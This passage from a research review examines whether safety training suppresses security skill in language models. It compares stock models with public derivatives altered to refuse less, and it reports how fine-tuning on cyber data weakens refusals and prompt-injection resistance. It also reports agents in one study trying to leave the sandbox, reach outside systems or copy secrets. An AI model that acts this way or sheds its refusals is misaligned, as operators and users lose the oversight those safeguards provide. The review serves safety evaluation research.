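A before-and-after test would also miss any reduction in security skill that a developer deliberately made before safety training began. The developer could filter security material out of the training data or use **unlearning**, which is further training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge. The scores before and after safety training could then be identical, even though the filtering or unlearning had lowered both.

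Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from Claude Opus 5 and, according to Quartz, took the same approach with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still gained security skill. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes this to general improvements.

Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of attempts on one of Anthropic's tests, and Claude Mythos 5 found them in 80%. Opus 5 produced working exploits for 4 challenges, while Mythos 5 produced them for 13. One would expect this if finding flaws depends mostly on general programming skill and exploiting them takes specific practice. But the two models also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much skill Anthropic gave up by withholding the training.

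### Training on security data weakens safety

Other researchers have done the reverse, training models on security data and measuring their safety. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) built a dataset of 54,928 security instructions with answers, including descriptions of phishing, malware and other attacks. They used it to train seven open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion weights.

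The trained models scored up to 92.5% on CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge, but all seven became less safe. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the model's instructions, fell from 0.95 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same team repeated the experiment with different testing software in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025). The team also made a second version of the dataset, in which each answer included warnings about misuse, legal limits and defensive uses. Many commercial models refused to help write this version, so the team used DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the failure rates of Mistral 7B in five of the seven categories tested.

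| Category | Before | After security data | After security data with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 16.7% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| Excessive agency | 14.2% | 63.6% | 10.5% |
| Embedding weaknesses | 21.1% | 64.5% | 7.3% |
| Misinformation | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Three other models followed much the same pattern. The warnings reduced failures below their original level in every category except misinformation. The team concludes that this approach preserves technical usefulness, but reports no security scores for the models trained with warnings. It is therefore unclear whether those models learned as much about security as the ones trained without warnings.

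Some of the failure rates also measure accuracy. The embedding category includes questions about prime numbers, and the misinformation category checks whether a model invents software packages that don't exist. A model that had merely become less accurate would fail more of these tests. The rise in prompt injection failures is more direct evidence of weaker safety.

This effect may not require security content. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a model that became much safer after additional safety training. Further training on just 100 harmless examples then moved its scores on two safety tests back towards their starting level. Refusals can evidently be fragile under many kinds of further training.

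Extra security training is a serious confounder because it can reduce refusals as well as add knowledge. Security training weakens safety, but safety training may not weaken security skill, because a refusal habit may be much easier to overwrite than knowledge from pretraining.

### Variation between fine-tuning runs

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found "surprising variance" in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Randomness in the models' answers also caused some of the variation.

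A larger study by some of the same researchers shows how much the conclusion can depend on the setup. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on five harmless datasets. They tried four settings for each combination of model and dataset, and tested the models after each of five passes through the data.

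Safety generally worsened during the first two passes and then improved. On average, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, ended up less safe than it began. The two 8-billion-parameter models finished about where they started, and Qwen-3-4B became safer. Harmless training could therefore appear to damage a model's safety after one pass but not after five.

The judge can introduce errors too. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions answered the safety questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so the results showed a loss of safety when the models had lost the ability to give a sensible answer. Testers can catch such errors by reading a sample of answers and by measuring ordinary ability alongside safety.

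These two studies measured variation in safety scores, so they don't show how much reasoning or security scores vary between training runs. At a minimum, those scores are uncertain because each test has a limited number of questions. For a score near 55% on GPQA's 198 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The 1-point loss that Huang and colleagues found in the DeepSeek model is therefore indistinguishable from zero, but the choice of questions can't plausibly explain the 31-point average loss from DirectRefusal.

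More test questions would narrow this uncertainty, but only repeated training runs would show how much the result depends on a particular run. The second study by ElZemity, Arief and Li averages five runs but does not specify whether the team trained each model five times or trained it once and tested it five times. Repeated tests of the same trained model would measure variation in its answers but not any variation caused by training.

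## Paired tests on finding and repairing vulnerable code

Since nobody has published security scores for one model before and after safety training, the best evidence on vulnerable code comes from comparisons of models from the same lineage. The most detailed is *Beyond Refusal*, by Li and colleagues. The derivative models it tested were slightly better than the stock models at locating vulnerable lines, and one produced far more Java patches that compiled. But when the requests avoided security language, the stock model completed slightly more repairs in every programming language tested.

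### Models, tasks and wordings

Li and colleagues paired each of two models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, with a public derivative. Both models in each pair received the same prompts and settings, and the same code scored their answers. The Gemma pair did every task, while the Qwen pair did only the three simplest.

| Task | How the test scores an answer | Requests per model | Pairs |
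|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether code is vulnerable | Right or wrong | 3,600 | Gemma, Qwen |
| Naming the weakness class | Exact match with the catalogue entry | 1,200 | Gemma, Qwen |
| Finding the vulnerable lines | Overlap with the labelled lines | 900, then 2,100 in a larger test | Gemma, Qwen |
| Finding the root cause | Overlap with the lines that explain the flaw | 180 | Gemma |
| Repairing Java code | Five successive checks on the patch | 177 | Gemma |
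| Repairing Python, C and C++ code | Similar checks | 136 | Gemma |

Most tasks came in three wordings. The neutral wording described the work as an ordinary code review, the authorized wording described it as a permitted security review, and the third used security terms such as the names of attack tactics. The defensive work and the kind of code were the same in all three. The Python, C and C++ repairs used only the neutral wording.

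Different publishers had prepared the two Qwen files, so the pair was less closely matched than the identical settings and shared 4-bit format suggest.

### Recognising and locating flaws

The table shows the results for the three simplest tasks, averaged over the three wordings. The scores measure end-to-end utility, so an unusable answer counts as zero.

| Result | Gemma stock | Gemma derivative | Qwen stock | Qwen derivative |
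|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: usable answers | 97.50% | 97.42% | 96.56% | 91.67% |
| Detection: score | 58.42% | 57.22% | 55.67% | 56.83% |
| Weakness class: usable answers | 97.33% | 97.33% | 97.67% | 92.67% |
| Weakness class: score | 19.25% | 18.50% | 13.50% | 15.83% |
| Vulnerable lines: usable answers | 97.00% | 97.00% | 99.33% | 98.22% |
| Vulnerable lines: score | 4.40% | 5.00% | 2.06% | 3.06% |

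Both Gemma models answered almost everything, so refusals can't explain the differences between their scores, which are small. On detection, the stock Gemma led by 1.2 percentage points, and the Qwen derivative led its stock model by about the same amount. The standard error of each gap is roughly 1.2 points if one ignores the pairing, so neither gap is good evidence of a difference in skill. All four models did only modestly better than the 50% expected from random guessing on these yes-or-no questions.

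The Qwen derivative gave fewer usable answers than its stock model, although its maker had altered it to refuse less. Most of the extra failures were therefore probably not refusals. Formatting errors are a more likely cause, since the scoring program also rejected badly formatted answers. Among usable answers to the detection questions, the derivative was right 62.0% of the time and the stock model 57.7%. The derivative therefore led by more in answer quality than in end-to-end utility, though the two percentages come from slightly different sets of questions.

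The score for finding vulnerable lines combines precision P, the share of the named lines that are vulnerable, with recall R, the share of the vulnerable lines that the model named:

**line-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)**

If a flaw occupies two lines and a model names four lines, one of them correct, then precision is 25%, recall is 50% and line-F1 is 33%. The models' line-F1 averaged 5% or less, so their answers would have been of little use to a reviewer.

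Li and colleagues repeated this task with 700 samples per wording. They also measured how often the model's top-ranked line was vulnerable.

| Wording | Gemma stock | Gemma derivative | Qwen stock | Qwen derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.57% | 11.86% | 6.57% | 10.00% |
| Authorized | 8.29% | 9.43% | 3.43% | 6.57% |
| Security terms | 8.14% | 9.00% | 2.29% | 4.29% |
| All | 9.00% | 10.10% | 4.10% | 6.95% |

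The derivative led in every row, but the evidence is much stronger for Qwen than for Gemma. The Gemma derivative's top line was correct 212 times out of 2,100 and the stock model's 189 times, a gap of 1.1 points with a standard error of about 0.9. For Qwen, the counts were 146 and 86, a gap of 2.9 points. That is more than twice its standard error, even if the three wordings of a sample count as only one independent observation.

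If safety training suppressed the stock models' performance on prompts with security language, the derivatives' lead should have grown as that language became more explicit. The lead shrank in both pairs when measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, it stayed about the same for Gemma and grew from 1.5 to 1.9 for Qwen, so the Qwen result depends on the measure used. Both derivatives also did worse as the language became more explicit.

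The two Gemma models nearly tied at identifying root causes. The stock model's top-ranked line was correct 53 times out of 180 and the derivative's 51 times, but the derivative had the higher line-F1 (10.08% versus 9.34%).

These results come from a single deterministic run of each model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was reported. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points. Single answers probably vary less than long agent runs, in which an early difference can affect every later step. Still, most of the diagnosis gaps are small enough that a slightly different setup could reverse them.

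### Java repairs

The repair test used 59 real vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a public collection of flaws in Java projects. Each vulnerability had three prompt wordings, which made 177 tasks per model. The test checked whether each answer contained a patch, whether the patch could be applied to the code, and whether the project then compiled. It also checked whether an input known to trigger the flaw no longer did so, and whether the project passed its wider tests.

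| Stage reached | Stock Gemma | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Patch applied | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
| Project compiled | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Trigger blocked | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| All tests passed | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

The derivative's advantage came from both coverage and quality. It produced 2.26 times as many usable patches, and its usable patches were also more likely to compile:

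- **Stock model:** 16 / 53 = 30%
- **Derivative:** 58 / 120 = 48%

The second ratio is 1.60, so the derivative produced about 3.6 times as many compiled patches overall (2.26 × 1.60). Coverage therefore accounts for more of the gap than quality does. The selection effect described earlier may also distort the two quality figures, because the stock model's 53 patches and the derivative's 120 cover different tasks. Li and colleagues don't report how the models compared on tasks where both supplied a patch.

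Among the patches that compiled, the two models blocked the trigger at similar rates, the stock model with 3 of 16 (19%) and the derivative with 12 of 58 (21%). These numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that the derivative understood the flaws better. Its lead in quality came from writing patches that fit the existing code and compiled, which any programming task requires.

Li and colleagues did not include ordinary bugs as control tasks, so the compilation results can't be attributed to suppressed security skill. A difference in general coding ability could also explain them, since the different Gemma derivative that David and Gervais tested was also better at ordinary coding.

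The final counts of 6 and 2 are too small to establish a difference. Both of the stock model's successes came under neutral wording, where the derivative had only one, so the models shared at most one success. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.29 if they shared none and 0.22 if they shared one. Both values are too low, because the test treats three requests about the same vulnerability as independent. The derivative's six successes cover four weakness classes, so they may involve fewer than six different vulnerabilities.

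Both models did poorly compared with specialised tools. *VulKey* (2026), which describes a repair system that uses patterns from past fixes, reports 18 successful repairs on Vul4J and cites 4, 9 and 11 for three earlier tools. The comparison is approximate because the tools may have had more information about each flaw or more attempts to fix it.

Newer and larger models also score low on strict repair tests. In *SecProbe* (2026), which tested coding agents on 353 tasks, the highest pass rate was 28.33%, achieved by the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Many agents made partial progress. On a scale where a complete repair scores 100, the vulnerable projects averaged 44.5 before the agents worked on them and between 50.87 and 76.43 afterwards. A low rate of complete repairs therefore does not by itself show that safety training has damaged a model's ability.

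The stock Gemma's trouble with compilation is harder to explain by general weakness. Google DeepMind reports that the model scored 80.0% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, but only 11 of its 59 neutral Java requests led to a project that compiled. Two differences unrelated to refusals could contribute to this gap. Competitive programming usually requires a short, self-contained program, whereas a patch must fit into a large project written by someone else. The 4-bit format may also have lowered the model's score.

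### Fewer patches after security wording

The wording of the request had a large effect on how many Java patches the stock model produced. Out of 59 requests in each wording, it gave:

- 32 usable patches under neutral wording
- 13 under authorized wording
- 8 under security terms

The derivative produced 40 usable patches under neutral wording and 80 under the other two combined, so its average rate stayed at 68%. The stock model's tendency to refuse, which the derivative mostly lacked, therefore probably caused much of the decline. The number of patches fell by more than half under the authorized wording, which was meant to reassure the model. Campbell and colleagues similarly found that models refused students more often when the students claimed authorization.

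However, the drop isn't a direct count of refusals, because a response was unusable whenever the program couldn't extract a patch from it. Advice in prose would fail just as a refusal would. The derivative failed this check on about a third of requests regardless of wording, presumably for reasons unrelated to safety. Some of the stock model's failures probably had the same causes.

The stock model completed no repairs under the authorized or security wording, while the derivative completed five. But the stock model supplied only 21 usable patches under those wordings, compared with the derivative's 80. Even if the stock model's patches had succeeded at the derivative's rate of 5 in 80, there would have been about a 26% chance of no successes. The wording clearly reduced the number of patches, but the final results can't show whether it also made the remaining patches worse.

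Li and colleagues conclude that refusals alone don't explain their results, because both models "usually answer". This holds for the diagnosis tasks, where coverage was above 90% for all four models, but not for the stock Gemma's Java repairs, where fewer than a third of its answers were usable. A security team that relied on the paper's general conclusion could underestimate how much of this loss it might recover by rewording its requests.

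### Neutral repair requests in three language groups

Li and colleagues then compared repairs in Java, Python, and C/C++, using only neutral wording. The Python flaws were a subset of *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a collection of 1,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The C/C++ flaws were a subset of Vul4C, a set of 144 vulnerabilities introduced in *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair. The table lists the stock model's count before the derivative's.

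| Result | Java, 59 flaws | Python, 71 flaws | C and C++, 65 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 32 / 40 | 68 / 61 | 62 / 54 |
| Patch applied, or test started | 29 / 38 | 61 / 58 | 58 / 50 |
| Project compiled | 11 / 19 | – | 36 / 29 |
| Trigger blocked | 3 / 2 | 6 / 6 | – |
| Final success | 2 / 1 | 6 / 5 | 7 / 4 |

The stock model had more final successes than the derivative in all three groups, for a total of 15 to 10, but this doesn't establish that it is better at repair. McNemar's test on the combined results gives a p-value of 0.42 if the two models repaired entirely different flaws, and 0.06 if the stock model repaired every flaw that the derivative did and five more. The result still counts against the idea that removing refusals generally makes a model better at repair.

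In Python, C and C++, the stock model gave 130 usable patches for 136 flaws and the derivative gave 115. This gap is harder to dismiss because it is about three times its standard error. The stock model evidently refused very few of these neutral requests, if any, so the derivative had little room to answer more of them. The derivative's extra failures suggest that the alteration, or the file conversion that followed, damaged its ability to produce a patch in the required form.

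These results fit the paper's caveat about quantization and file conversion better than its claim to vary only safety state. A change that affected only refusals would not make Gemma produce fewer usable patches for Python and C, or Qwen give fewer usable answers about weakness classes.

Such damage could also hide a benefit. If the alteration made the derivative worse at formatting patches but also removed its reluctance, the two effects would partly cancel out. Testing several derivatives of the same stock model, made by different people, would help separate these effects, because a loss that appeared in only one derivative would probably come from how its maker prepared it.

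### Authorization and vocabulary

The three wordings can't separate the effect of permission from the effect of vocabulary, because the authorized wording also mentioned security. Li and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on the Gemma pair with 300 samples for finding vulnerable lines and 397 for naming weakness classes. They tested each sample with and without a clause saying that the work was an authorized internal security review. They combined each version with four levels of vocabulary:

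1. **Neutral:** no security terms from the study's list
2. **Scenario:** mild language about a security review and who might exploit a flaw
3. **Tactic and pattern:** one attack tactic and one type of weakness or attack
4. **Dense:** two terms of each kind

The derivative was better at finding vulnerable lines in all eight combinations, but without the authorization clause its lead was at most 1.29 percentage points. When the vocabulary was neutral, the stock model was better on weakness classes, with or without the authorization clause. Adding security terms moved the advantage towards the derivative.

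In a straight-line fit to the results without the clause, the derivative gained 0.81 points on the stock model with each level of vocabulary, or about 2.4 points from neutral to dense. For vulnerable lines, it gained only 0.25 points per level. Li and colleagues present these trends as descriptive, and four levels are too few to establish a steady relationship.

In the main study, the stock Gemma model named the correct weakness class for 23.0% of samples under neutral wording, 17.25% under authorized wording and 17.5% with security terms. The derivative scored 18.0%, 18.75% and 18.75%. The stock model lost its lead because its own accuracy fell, while the derivative's changed by less than one percentage point.

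Most of this decline must have come from wrong answers rather than unusable ones. The stock model gave 92 correct answers out of 400 under neutral wording and 69 under authorized wording, a loss of 23. It gave only about 32 unusable answers across all 1,200 requests, and at its usual accuracy, about seven of those would otherwise have been correct.

The follow-up experiment suggests that vocabulary caused this reversal, since adding the authorization clause to a neutral request did not produce one. But the experiment didn't include repairs, where wording had its largest effect, so it is still unknown whether the stock model produced fewer Java patches because of the claim of permission, the mention of security or the combination.

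A model can also change many of its answers while its average score stays similar. Li and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same samples under security and neutral vocabulary. Without the authorization clause, the stock model assigned a different weakness class to 28% of samples at the mildest level of security vocabulary and 33% at the densest. The derivative did so for about 29% at every level. Since the derivative was altered to refuse less but was nearly as unstable, the tendency to refuse can explain only a small part of this instability.

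Other research suggests that wording can affect security answers even when models don't refuse. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on unchanged code while varying the text around it. For example, they might ask a model to verify that the code meets security standards or to identify threats. All eight models changed some of their verdicts.

The more alarming wording usually made models more likely to call code vulnerable, almost as much for harmless code as for flawed code. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw. Shahriar and colleagues didn't compare models with and without safety training, so they can't say where this sensitivity comes from. Li and colleagues' detection score could hide such a shift because it measures only whether the verdict was right.

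Li and colleagues' experiment also lacks a second neutral wording. Some of the changed answers might have appeared after any rephrasing, even one without security terms. Testers could write two or more neutral versions of each request, measure how much the answers change between them, and subtract that from the change seen with security language.

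## Paired tests of security agents, with ordinary coding as a control

Li and colleagues gave their models one request at a time and had no ordinary programming tasks for comparison. In May 2026, David and Gervais published a study that ran four stock models and a derivative of each as agents, which read files, used tools and wrote reports inside a sandbox. They also gave every model some ordinary coding tasks under the same harness. Both Gemma derivatives solved more security tasks than their stock models, but their lead on ordinary coding was even larger. Results from other studies also suggest that the stock Gemma models are much more capable than these scores imply.

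### Tasks, models and scoring

The suite has 30 small security tasks, six in each of five classes. David and Gervais wrote the faulty programs themselves, so the programs are unlikely to have been in any model's training data.

| Class | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Locating a flaw | Name the file, the function and the cause |
| Checking reachability | Show whether an outsider's input can reach the flawed code in a local service |
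| Proving the trigger | Show inside the sandbox that the flaw can be triggered |
| Verifying a patch | Show that a repaired version blocks the same trigger |
| Writing a report | Describe the impact, the evidence and the repair, without reusable attack details |

Two of the four stock models belong to Google's Gemma 4 family, the larger called 31B and the smaller 26B A4B. The other two were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Each model attempted every task five times with different random seeds, for 150 runs per model. The stock models and derivatives together account for 1,200 of the study's 1,500 security runs. In the other 300, the stock Gemma 4 31B worked under different prompts, one of which stated that the work was authorized.

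A program checked files, command output, the state of services and the final report to decide whether each run succeeded. The agent's own claim of success did not count, and neither did a success that broke the sandbox rules.

The program also gave each run an evidence score from 0 to 5. An agent earned one point for reading the expected file, and one each for naming the file, the function or other symbol, the type of problem, and a piece of evidence from the code. The program searched for expected words, so a correct explanation in different words could lose points. Two language-model reviewers checked 120 of the Gemma runs without knowing which model had produced them. Their ratings matched the program's exactly only 57% and 60% of the time, but were within one step at least 97% of the time. The score is too coarse to judge a single run but should be adequate for averages over 150 runs.

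### Results for the four pairs

| Pair | Stock successes | Derivative successes | Stock evidence score | Derivative evidence score | Derivative runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 21 of 150 (14.0%) | 3.27 | 3.91 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | 16 of 150 (10.7%) | 1.64 | 4.12 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | 3.17 | 3.21 | 0.0% |
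| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | 2.80 | 0.21 | 3.3% |

The Qwen and Llama derivatives did worse than their stock models, but chance could explain both gaps. The p-value is 0.18 for Qwen, and 0.06 for Llama even when repeated attempts at the same task are treated as independent. The study therefore doesn't support a general claim that derivatives are better or worse than stock models at security work.

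No Gemma model proved a trigger or verified a patch in any run. In the other three classes, the larger Gemma derivative succeeded in 21 of 90 runs (23%) and the smaller one in 16 of 90 (18%). David and Gervais had expected derivatives to do better at building and validating a demonstration, because these steps resemble what safety training discourages. The tasks that test this most directly provided no evidence either way, because both models in each Gemma pair scored zero on them.

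An action counted as unsafe if the agent tried to leave the sandbox, reach an outside system, copy secrets it had no reason to touch, or write reusable attack instructions. The smaller Gemma derivative did at least one of these in eight runs, which is one unsafe run for every two successes, while its stock model had no unsafe runs. Under David and Gervais's rules, a gain in success that comes with more unsafe actions is a trade-off rather than a plain improvement. The larger derivative had no unsafe runs, so reducing refusals doesn't seem to lead to unsafe actions in every case.

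### What happened in the runs

The runs of the larger Gemma pair contained no refusals and no suppressed actions, the study's term for cases where an agent holds back a step the task requires. Refusal therefore can't explain why the derivative succeeded 20 more times than the stock model.

The two models differed mainly in how precisely they reported what they had read. In one task, both opened the correct file and wrote a plausible report. The derivative named the flawed function, `open_user_file`, and explained how the code joined pieces of text into an unsafe file path. The stock model named `read_user_file` instead and failed. Across all security runs, the derivative named the expected symbol 81% of the time and the stock model 41%. This difference accounts for 0.40 of the 0.64-point gap in their evidence scores.

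Telling the larger stock model that its work was authorized, defensive and confined to a sandbox did not help. It succeeded in none of 150 runs with this statement, compared with one without it, and its evidence score rose only from 3.27 to 3.36. David and Gervais also tried three other wordings on ten tasks, with no successes. The model had not been refusing, so the statement could change little. In Li and colleagues' Java repairs, by contrast, wording that mentioned authorization more than halved the number of usable patches from a stock Gemma model. The agent test could not have detected a similar drop in success rate, because the model succeeded only once even without the statement.

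Tool use was the main cause of failure in 124 of the Llama derivative's 150 runs, compared with 35 of the stock model's. The derivative's evidence score of 0.21 means it usually did not read the right file. Only 26 of its runs failed for other reasons. The stock model succeeded in 5 of the 115 runs that did not fail because of tool use, and a model with that success rate would have about a 31% chance of no successes in 26 runs. The comparison therefore shows that the derivative was bad at operating this harness, but provides almost no evidence about its security skill.

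### The same pairs on ordinary coding

David and Gervais used two sets of control tasks. The first contains 12 everyday coding jobs, such as finding a wrong branch condition, correcting a parsing error or diagnosing a failed test. The second contains eight short repair exercises modelled on two standard programming tests. With five seeds per task, each model did 60 runs on the first set and 40 on the second, or 800 in total across the four pairs. The harness and the kind of automatic checks were the same as in the security tests.

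The last two columns below subtract the derivative's gain on control tasks from its gain on security tasks, in percentage points.

| Pair | Security gain | Everyday coding, stock to derivative | Standard exercises, stock to derivative | Security-specific effect, using everyday coding | Security-specific effect, using standard exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +13.3 | 0.0% to 40.0% | 0.0% to 37.5% | −26.7 | −24.2 |
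| Gemma 4 26B A4B | +10.7 | 0.0% to 51.7% | 0.0% to 25.0% | −41.0 | −14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | −3.3 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 2.5% to 2.5% | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.3 | 1.7% to 0.0% | 0.0% to 0.0% | −1.7 | −3.3 |

Every estimate is negative, meaning that Gemma's derivatives gained less on security than on ordinary coding. They should have gained more on security if safety training had specifically suppressed Gemma's security skill. Leaving out the two classes that no Gemma model could solve doesn't change the direction of the result. The larger derivative's security gain rises to 22 points, still well below its 39-point gain on the two control sets combined.

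The larger derivative improved on its stock model more in ordinary coding than in security by both measures below, though the choice of scale can reverse such a result. It removed 13% of the stock model's failures on security and 39% on coding. Its odds of success were about 17 times the stock model's on security and about 129 times on coding. The odds calculation adds half a success and half a failure to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

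The derivatives may have gained less on security than on coding because the security tasks were harder, so the smaller gain doesn't show that safety training helped Gemma with security. The stock model scored zero on both kinds of task. Testers normally want scores on the control tasks to match like this, but matching zeros don't show that the tasks are equally hard. A model that narrowly fails every coding task and badly fails every security task would also score zero on both, and an equal improvement in skill would then raise its coding score much more.

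The control sets are also small. On the eight standard exercises, David and Gervais's comparison by task gives a p-value of 0.25 for the larger pair, as it would if the derivative solved three exercises on all five attempts and never solved the other five. Three successes in eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%, so this set can't show whether the coding gain was larger than the security gain. The evidence that a coding gain existed is stronger. Over both control sets, the derivative must have solved at least eight different tasks to reach its total of 39 successes, while the stock model solved none. If the two models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

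### The four conditions applied to Gemma

David and Gervais would attribute a gap to a security-specific effect of safety training only if all four of their conditions held. The Qwen and Llama pairs do not meet the first condition because their derivatives did not succeed more often.

| Condition | Evidence from the Gemma pairs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The derivative succeeds more often | 21 successes against 1, and 16 against 0 | Met |
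| The stock model refuses more or omits more security-specific work | No refusals in the larger pair, but less precise reports | Doubtful |
| The losses occur at necessary security steps | The derivatives gained at locating flaws, checking reachability and writing reports | Unclear |
| Ordinary coding shows no comparable gap | Gaps of 25 to 52 percentage points | Not met |

The second condition is doubtful because a model could name the wrong function in any code. Counting this mistake as an omission of security work would require evidence that the stock model names functions correctly when the bug is unrelated to security, but the model scored zero on the control tasks, which suggests that it doesn't.

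The third condition depends on labels for where each run failed, and the reviewers' check gives reason to doubt those labels. The two reviewers gave the same label to 73% of the runs they read, but they agreed with the study's original labels on only 37% and 47%. When a run failed to prove a trigger or verify a patch, they chose the same subtype only 35% of the time. The main text reports kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, as 0.35, but the appendix shows that 0.35 is the raw agreement and kappa is 0.21. The reviewers agreed much more often on whether a run had succeeded (93%) and whether it contained a refusal (100%), so the counts of successes and refusals are more reliable than the labels for which step went wrong.

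### Whether a score near zero measures the model or the harness

In David and Gervais's pilot runs under the strict harness, the stock Gemma models kept repeating the same request for a list of files or sending malformed commands. The final scores alone would have made the models seem unable to find flaws. The researchers recognised the problem with tool use in the records and used the tolerant harness for all the full tests.

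On the ten tasks run under both harnesses, switching to the tolerant harness doubled the larger derivative's successes to 10 of 50. The stock model it was derived from still solved nothing, but that model's evidence score rose from 0.20 to 3.36. The tolerant harness may have caused some of that rise, because it opened a relevant file for any model that repeatedly requested the file list, and reading the expected file earns a point. The researchers also chose the harness's repairs after seeing official models' errors. They did not add comparable repairs for the Llama derivative, whose tool failures continued under the tolerant harness.

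The repairs removed the visible tool failures, but something still seems to have been limiting the stock Gemma models, because neither solved a single ordinary coding task in 100 runs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, the developer's page on these models, lists scores of 86.4% and 85.5% on a test of tool use in a simulated shop, in addition to the high LiveCodeBench score mentioned earlier. A developer has reason to present its models favourably, but an outside result also makes zero look implausible. *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI, reports that the larger model scored 53.92% on part of SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in Python projects.

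Two other studies ran the stock models as agents and help narrow down the cause. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested the agents on defensive work, turning reports about attackers into rules that detect the same attacks in a company's logs. On a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, the larger Gemma scored 0.52 and the smaller 0.47 when they could reason at length before answering. That option is off by default, and without it they scored 0.39 and 0.35. If David and Gervais kept the default, their stock models performed below their best, but the drop is too small to explain a score of zero.

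Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, switched off lengthy reasoning for every model and tested them as customer-service agents for a simulated bank. The larger stock Gemma handled 89.7% to 93.6% of 156 cases correctly under five harnesses. In one harness, it had to call a single tool at a time, read the result and decide what to do next, much as in David and Gervais's study. Some cases only required the agent to decline a customer's request, which is easier than finding a bug, but a model with this score can evidently operate tools.

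In David and Gervais's own study, stock Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded eight times on the security tasks and stock Llama 3.1 8B five times, while Gemma 4 31B succeeded once. The two smaller models date from 2024 and have about a quarter as many weights as Gemma, which dates from 2026, so it is hard to believe that they are better at security.

The harness can't be the whole explanation either, because the Gemma derivatives used it to solve up to half of the ordinary coding tasks. The most likely cause is a poor fit between the harness and the stock files, perhaps in the chat template, the file conversion or the exact answer format the checks required. Safety training could conceivably have made the stock model worse at following the harness's format, but the study has no evidence of this. Testers could look for the cause by converting both Gemma models from full precision with the same program,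 using the same template for both, and repeating the coding tasks before any security test.

In one of the tasks that no model solved, the larger Gemma derivative named the correct file and function and described the trigger, but did not supply the executable demonstration that the check required. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, found the same gap between identifying a flaw and demonstrating it. They asked stock Qwen models to produce an input that crashes a flawed version of a real program but not the repaired version. In almost every run they examined, including failed ones, the model named the vulnerable function.

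But many of their runs went on to produce a working input. Across 12 model configurations and ten tasks, 211 of 360 runs (59%) succeeded, and a model with only 4 billion weights succeeded in 14 of 30. These Qwen models are newer than the one David and Gervais tested, and the flaws are public, so their training data may have described some of them. The harness also gave the agents more help. It ran each attempted input against both versions of the program, returned feedback, and allowed unlimited retries within two hours. Agents submitted about ten inputs per run on average. A score of zero on proving triggers may therefore depend heavily on how much feedback the agent gets.

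The Qwen results also make low-precision files a less likely cause of Gemma's zeros. One 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 18 of 30 runs at 16 bits per weight, 17 at 8 bits and 19 at 4 bits.

### How a shared harness can favour one model of a pair

Testing both models under the same harness seems fair, but it removes the harness from the comparison only if both models react to it in the same way:

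**measured gap = gap in skill + (harness effect on derivative − harness effect on stock model)**

The part in brackets is zero when the harness lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. David and Gervais's strict harness clearly did not affect both equally, since it stopped the larger stock Gemma every time but almost never stopped its derivative.

Estimates of how large such differences usually are vary across studies of ordinary agents. In Huyut's bank, the gap between a model's best and worst harness was 11.5 percentage points for one model and 1.9 for another. The first model ranked top of four under one harness and bottom under another, but the evidence that the four models responded differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07). *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a gap of 9.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a coding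 test under one harness and 55.4% under another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of models on the same test.

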